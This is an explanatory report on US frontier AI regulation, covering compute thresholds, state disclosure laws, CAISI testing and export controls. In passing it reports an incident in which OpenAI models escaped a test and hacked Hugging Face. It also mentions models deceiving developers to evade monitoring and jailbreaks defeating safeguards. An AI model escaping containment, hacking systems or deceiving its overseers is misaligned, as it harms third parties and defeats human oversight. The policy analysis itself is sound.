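# Pathways to frontier AI regulation: voluntary disclosure, mandatory testing and export controls

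## What are the two routes to regulating frontier AI?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules by which governments oversee the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments worry about what a model might do, or help someone do, such as break into a power grid or design a pathogen. They also worry about who gets access to it, above all a rival state. The first worry has led to rules on openness and testing, most of which began as voluntary company practices. The second has led to export controls, an older branch of law that officials have recently applied to computer chips. The American government used both routes in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to show the government their strongest models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign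 user of its two newest models.

### What counts as a frontier model

Frontier AI has no settled definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) observes. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Data on AI Models*, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

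These lines all move as better models appear, which suits researchers but suits legislatures less well, because a company wants to know whether the law will cover its model before it spends the money. Most lawmakers have therefore picked a fixed amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than operations per second. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full capacity for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, according to calculations in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024).

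Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). President Biden had used the same number in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The gap between the two thresholds is smaller than it looks, because Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which means it grows tenfold in about twenty months.

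Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for counting the operations used to train a model, even though the concern is what the model can do. More compute has tended to yield more capable models, along curves regular enough that researchers call them scaling laws. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small firms. California's bill was intended to do this. A statement in the Legislature's analysis describes the companies it would cover as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models.

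Heim and Koessler also make clear that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, then choose safeguards based on what that scrutiny finds. The filter also misses more than it used to, because developers can now add a good deal of capability after training by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model used more compute when answering. A threshold on training compute would miss the second model.

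### A worked example

For language models there is a standard shortcut, which the European Commission (2025) includes in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model (its weights, roughly speaking), and tokens are the word-fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, plus about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

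6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is twelve times the European threshold and a fifth above the Californian one. About 100,000 A100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take sixteen weeks to do that much computation.

The shortcut holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those the formula should count only the active parameters. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would make no difference for this model in Europe, but it could put the model below a 10^26 threshold, since reducing the estimate by 30 per cent leaves 8.4 × 10^25.

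The rules must also define which operations count. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has built a frontier model. The Commission also counts compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but excludes failed experiments and safety tests. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main run because the rest usually came to about 1 per cent of it. That was reasonable in 2024 but is much less so now that developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

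### Five instruments that people confuse

Arguments about "regulating" or "licensing" frontier AI often run together five quite different demands on a developer.

Disclosure is the mildest approach. The developer must publish or report its safety framework, test results and serious incidents. The framework sets out which severe risks the developer tests for, what safeguards it uses and how it decides on release. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must post its framework online and follow it, and must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The state can seek civil penalties if the company breaks these duties or misleads people about catastrophic risk. The act does not let officials reject a framework as too weak or hold back a release.

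Testing requires the developer to hand over the model, or access to it, so that someone can find out what it can do. The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It works through voluntary agreements with developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The June 2026 order also gave a role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic-intelligence and codebreaking agency. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by their hacking ability on a classified benchmark, not by compute.

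Testing gives the state information about a model. The state may share its findings and hope that the developer fixes the problem, but the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) expressly rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The public may learn nothing from the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that earlier government agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the testing. A country can therefore have testing without disclosure, while California has disclosure but does not make testing compulsory.

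An audit covers more than a test. A tester might measure whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. An auditor would also check whether the company ran the tests it described, whether its security would prevent theft, and whether anyone pressured the safety team to sign off early. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against a standard, both based on deep access to non-public information. The developer must therefore open its records to auditors and let its staff talk to them. The state can act indirectly by setting standards for auditors, disqualifying bad ones and using their findings as evidence, but a bad audit report does not by itself force a developer to stop anything.

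Stopping a model's release requires release authority, the legal power to block, delay or reverse it. The developer must obey the decision even if it disagrees with the evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has held a version of this power. It can require a provider to fix a model or recall it from the market, and can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to recall a model is different from a requirement that developers get permission before releasing one.

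Export licensing looks similar but regulates the transfer of technology to other countries and foreign nationals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs American export controls and can require a company to obtain a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes two features of these controls that matter for AI. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, by letter, without the public consultation normally needed for a new regulation, and the government can then grant or refuse the licence.

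An export licence requirement may disrupt service for domestic customers, even though it doesn't formally apply to them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it complied with the June order by switching both models off for everybody for 18 days. The news site Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, concluded that a licensing regime had arrived, though "not the one anyone asked for". That seems a fair description of the effect, but a licence to export is legally different from a licence to release. It also remains unsettled whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Tech Policy Press points out that traditional controls assume an item moves from one jurisdiction to another, and a hosted model typically stays on its American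 server.

### The two routes

The disclosure-and-testing route starts with companies voluntarily publishing safety frameworks. Legislators then make publication mandatory, and the disclosures give them grounds to require testing and perhaps to establish government authority over model releases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued for the early part of this sequence, with government building on what companies already do. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives the fullest account of the whole sequence in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. He argues that the dangers were too ill-defined in 2023 and 2024 for good legislation, so transparency was the right first step. He says the dangers are now clearer, and he wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological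 weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three.

Amodei runs a company that these rules would bind, so he has a stake in the history he gives. But the early steps have some independent support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frontier AI frameworks and found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding failed. The later steps have much less support so far.

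This route aims to protect anyone, in any country, from being harmed by a model or by someone misusing it. Legislatures and civilian agencies do most of the regulating, and binding measures generally need a new statute.

The export-control route starts from concern about a foreign rival, which for the United States is mainly China. The executive branch acts first, and it can act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gives it authority. The aim is to protect national security and the country's technological lead by keeping the capability from foreign governments and individuals. Officials began by controlling chips, then sought to control model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work, which a thief can copy), and now seek to control use of the running model. On its own, this route would not restrict a dangerous model that only Americans could use.

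No government follows either route exactly. Amodei argues for both in one essay, and wants tighter chip controls because he expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power. CAISI and BIS belong to the same department. The voluntary testing scheme is based on national-security concerns and gives an intelligence chief a central role. The June export order nominally belongs to the other route, but it followed a dispute over a safety defect, a "jailbreak" (a way round a model's safeguards). Other writers treat the routes as alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

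Six questions make it possible to compare arrangements as unlike as these:

- Who decides? It could be a legislature, a technical agency, the head of an intelligence service or the company itself.
- On what legal basis? Some schemes have a statute written for AI. Others borrow an older one, or rest on agreements that a company is free to decline.
- What triggers action? A compute total, a test result and an incident are all possible triggers, and so is the nationality of a customer.
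- What evidence does the decision need? In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and Rozenshtein called the letter that settled the matter, for the time being, "standardless".
- What is the remedy? A fine leaves the model in use, whereas a recall or a refused licence can take it away from people who had come to rely on it.
- Who can review the decision, and how soon? Even Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block a release, asks for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and a court ruling that arrives a year later is not much of a safeguard for a model with a few months at the frontier.

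## How did voluntary disclosure become law, and what has it revealed?

American disclosure rules began as voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would have outside experts help test their models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, and report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits. They faced no fines for breaking these promises, but by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each turned much of the list into law, with penalties. Some legislators had wanted more, including a power to shut models down and a ban on releasing dangerous ones. Those provisions were dropped during negotiations, and only Illinois kept mandatory outside audits.

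### From promises to a veto

After the White House meeting, the leading developers began writing safety frameworks. Anthropic called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI a Preparedness Framework. Each is roughly a set of promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before going further. The company chooses the risks, the thresholds and the safeguards. According to CSET, OpenAI's framework focuses on cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI that improves itself.

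The Seoul commitments of May 2024 made this an industry-wide practice. By CSIS's count, twenty companies signed, promising to manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable and be open with outsiders, including governments. They also promised to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable, which none of the three state laws requires.

That promise has had at least one apparent success. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a limited set of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security holes. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul pledge, but adds that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do it and that another company might have decided differently. CSET points out that a company may feel pressure to release a model that crosses its own risk threshold if it expects a competitor to release something similar anyway.

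California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to replace this goodwill with law. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely, along with copies and lightly modified versions. The bill would also have imposed duties on outside auditors and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. According to CSIS, even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found these requirements too burdensome at the time.

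Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The objection is reasonable, but if anything it applies more strongly to the law he signed a year later, which keeps the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues.

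### What survived the bargaining

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices and outsiders would get enough information to check them. In July 2025, Wiener announced amendments to his new bill, SB 53, that followed this approach by requiring the largest companies to publish their safety practices (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

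The July version had more verification in it than the final one. It required large developers to retain an outside evaluator, and legislators removed that duty before the final vote. The California State Assembly's analysis of the last amendments lists several other cuts:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally became confidential summaries for a state office. Earlier drafts would have made them public.
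- Some kinds of safety incident now count only if they actually cause harm.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's RAISE Act lost even more. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes annual safety reviews and penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Earlier drafts had also contained compulsory outside audits, whistleblower protections and a duty not to deploy models that posed too high a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers, and she signed the rewrite on 27 March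 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which other bills moved towards SB 53 once it had set a benchmark that industry could accept.

Illinois then took the opposite approach to audits. Its SB 315 copies most of the Californian text but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to MeriTalk SLG, the bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

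The bargaining did broaden the legislation in a few ways. SB 53 added coverage of the risk that a model might evade its developer's control, and New York and Illinois followed. All three laws also classify an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, whereas earlier bills had used 100 deaths. But no state has enacted a shutdown requirement or a ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous.

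### The three laws compared

The table draws on AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "Large developer" means a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In early December 2026, only California's law was in force.

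| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Who is covered | Every developer above the threshold, with most duties on large developers | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's universities | Every developer above the threshold, with most duties on large developers |
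| What large developers publish | A safety framework; a report with each new model that summarises risk assessments and their results | Same, but the framework must describe practices "in detail" | Same as California, with summaries in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit report |
| What they send the state in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Same as New York |
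| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the act | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
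| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. Even the New York maximum is small for these companies, as a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

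New York's law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can write further reporting and publication rules. California's emergency-services office, which receives the reports there, has no comparable power to add to what companies must disclose. New York could therefore end up with stricter requirements, even though the two statutes look similar today.

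None of the laws requires a developer to publish the training compute that determines whether the law applies to it, so outsiders have to guess. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's public estimates put only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10^26 operations. Other developers had probably passed that threshold by then, but with no public estimates for their models. New York and Illinois will at least publish lists of the large developers that have registered.

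Whistleblower protection matters more in AI than in most industries because much of the relevant evidence never leaves the company. CSET cites an open letter in which current and former AI employees argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal act. SB 53 helps by making it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, and by protecting some employees who report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no rule.

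The whistleblower protection in California's act covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Others who discover a problem, such as an engineer on another team or a researcher whose work is unrelated to safety, must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The act does have some force for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that retaliation was a contributing factor, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Illinois copied the protection but left out that rule.

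### Why Illinois's audit matters

If a company promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test on every new model before staff use it widely, but a team skips the test, California's Attorney General could sue the company for breaking its framework. The Attorney General would first have to find out, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

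From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to retain an auditor every year and give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The auditor could also ask for test records. It reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. A named lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

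The act also tries to keep auditors honest. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. It does still choose the auditor and pay the fee, so an auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be agreeable. (Financial auditing has the same problem.)

The audit, billed as a "first-in-the-nation" requirement, is limited in several ways. It tests compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, which lets each company write its own framework. An auditor can therefore report that a company followed its framework without having to judge whether the framework is adequate. The frontier audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would go further by applying an outside standard. The audit's stated scope also does not include the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section. The developer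 may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. The state has a right to see the report only "with redactions", so officials may not see everything the auditor saw.

Qualified auditors may also be hard to find, because the profession has only a year and a half to develop. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), advises developers to start looking early, because conventional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the act requires.

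Even so, this seems the most important difference among the three laws. For the first time in the United States, somebody outside the company will have a legal duty to compare what it published with what it did. The rule may also shape what comes from Washington. Illinois will let a developer comply through an equivalent federal scheme, but only one that includes independent audits at least as strict. (Congress could override that condition by preempting the state laws.)

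### What the record shows so far

California has published no figures on how SB 53 is working. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. New York's reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. For now, the evidence comes from outside graders, policy researchers and one large incident.

The graders were unimpressed with the voluntary period. CSIS brings together three of their exercises:

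- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index graded the biggest developers on their safety and security measures. Only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.
- The Seoul Commitment Tracker marked companies on how well they had kept their Seoul promises. Anthropic came top with a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.
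- SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave its best performer 34 per cent and called every company's practices weak or very weak.

These grades depend on each grader's view of good practice. Outsiders also have trouble telling a company that did no testing from one that tested but did not disclose it, which is part of the case for compulsory disclosure. Still, three separate exercises produced much the same verdict. Oxford researchers found a great deal of agreement between published company frameworks and the European Union's code of practice. So companies had largely converged on what to write down, but had not yet persuaded outsiders that they carried it out well.

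The 2025 index provides a baseline for checking whether those scores rose after SB 53 took effect. But it would be hard to separate the law's effect from that of other changes in 2026, including much more capable models and greater attention from Washington.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, is the fullest review of SB 53's first year. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues treat the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may entrench the wrong policy but waiting too long may leave people exposed. The law is meant to generate evidence in the meantime. They consider it a critical first step, but think California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. They also stress that many practical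 questions remain open, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

The Carnegie team is close to its subject, perhaps closer than is ideal. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. These ties don't make the team's conclusions wrong, and few people in this field have none.

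*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws and also favours compulsory transparency as a starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It scores SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and finds only partial or vague alignment. Both papers judge the design of the laws from their texts, and neither establishes whether companies have become safer.

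The most telling evidence is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Wiener called the omission a mistake.

The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" makes it fairly clear how this could happen. An event counts if it meets one of four tests:

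- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. For a risk to be catastrophic, it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person is killed or injured.
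- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

A model can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these, since it may do so without hurting anyone, causing $1 billion in damage or deceiving its developer. The late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which excluded many of the near misses from which a regulator might learn most. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of planes that almost collided.

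New York and Illinois use the same four tests. They set a 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline does not increase the range of events that must be reported.

OpenAI's position has shifted considerably. In 2023 it advocated licensing for powerful models, and it later opposed SB 53. In August 2026, after the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

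### Is disclosure enough?

The main complaint about these laws is that the developer controls nearly every step. It writes the framework, sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, runs the assessment and summarises the results. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. It also decides what to redact, on grounds that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 gives no state office a routine right to read it.

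Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones, because a precise promise creates more legal risk. A lawyer might sensibly advise a client to replace "we will run these four tests before release" with "we will conduct appropriate testing". New York's requirement that frameworks describe practices "in detail" discourages this a little, and its new office could discourage it further through its rules. California has to rely on public embarrassment or on a court's reading of what the statute requires.

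Another weakness is that the state laws require only summaries of the assessments and results. A reader can learn that a company tested for biological risk and found it acceptable, without being able to tell whether the test was any good. CSET argued in 2025 that companies should publish enough supporting evidence, from tests and from deliberate attempts to break their models, for outside experts to form their own opinions.

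Defenders of disclosure argue that it supplies the facts that better rules will need, though they mostly accept that it cannot make a model safe. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* describes transparency as the information infrastructure for future AI policy. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that because experts do not yet agree on standards for dangerous behaviour, the state should collect reports first and build rules around risks that have actually appeared. Reason, the Carnegie team and a conservative think tank all support some version of this argument, though they would probably disagree about what should come next.

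Disclosure laws penalize misleading statements, which gives developers a reason to describe their safety work accurately, although the laws excuse false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also reach companies that would otherwise have published nothing, which the voluntary Seoul commitments could not do. Starting with disclosure also has a political advantage, since SB 1047 would have required much more and did not become law.

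But the argument works only if the important facts reach the people who write the rules, and the first year gives limited support for that. The hack did lead to calls for a stronger law, including one from the company responsible, so evidence can influence policy as defenders of disclosure expect, but SB 53's reporting duty did not supply that evidence. The obvious fix would be a wider definition of an incident, which would not require the state to approve models or set technical standards. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough," as Americans for Responsible Innovation recalled.

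By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The statute does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so any change to that definition would have to start in the Legislature. Until then, a low count in the state's first incident report will be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that little went wrong in 2026 or that the definition excluded most of what did.

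## How does the US government test frontier models today?

The US government tests unreleased frontier models only when the developer agrees, under two overlapping arrangements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, works under agreements with individual companies, the first of which date from August 2024. A White House framework, set up under the June executive order, has been in place since August 2026. Neither gives officials the power to hold back a model.

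### From safety institute to CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its mandate to focus more on national-security risks and foreign developments, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The focus areas NIST (2026) listed for CAISI in March include spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. The listed area closest to safety testing is support for the "secure deployment" of American AI.

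The testing agreements continued after CAISI's change of name. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and testers want to find out what an attacker could get from it once the refusals are gone. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and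 the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

Testing a frontier model takes longer than giving it an exam. IFP explains that a model's performance depends increasingly on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. Testers therefore have to try several set-ups to find out the most it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

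Only part of this work is published. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the weights. Both reports cover models that are now far behind the frontier, so they give little idea of what officials have learned about the newest ones.

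### Money and staff

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) put CAISI's budget at $15 million in August 2026 and called that too small for systematic testing. The figure comes from IFP, which added the $10 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026 to half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so CAISI's budget would fall without new money.

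The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to NIST's June *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). IFP puts the total at $27 million. Congress sets the final amount, and some members support funding this work. In April, U.S. House members (2026) asked the appropriations committees to fully fund NIST's AI work, which had received $55 million the year before, including $10 million for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

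IFP estimates that the smallest useful version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, roughly the sum requested. It could run core tests on new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. Carrying out everything in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan that relates to preparing for advanced AI would cost $84 million. IFP wants a bigger CAISI, and its total depends on guesses about staffing, which it based on interviews with testing organisations and the size of comparable bodies. The comparison with Britain is harder to dismiss. The United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does.

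IFP's cost estimates allow about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts.

### How Mythos changed the policy

The Trump administration favoured rapid development with few restrictions until April 2026, when Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement caused alarm in Washington, and the White House began to back some safety measures.

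According to IFP, the government scrambled to respond after the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The White House assembled a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. CAISI had had a testing agreement with Anthropic since 2024, but that evidently did little to prepare the rest of the government.

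CAISI's three new agreements came the next month. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them "a sharp change" in approach. That probably overstates it a little, because the Action Plan had given CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models nine months before Mythos appeared. Mythos made the job urgent and drew in the security agencies and the Treasury, which soon had a larger formal role than CAISI.

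### The order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

Despite the delay, the signed executive order was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft; some in the industry had wanted 14. It also adds the Commerce Secretary to the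 officials who must be consulted.

Much of the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3 sets up the testing scheme, which works like this:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
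2. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. **Access.** The developer can then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
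4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose together which organisations get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. **No licensing.** Under the final clause, none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

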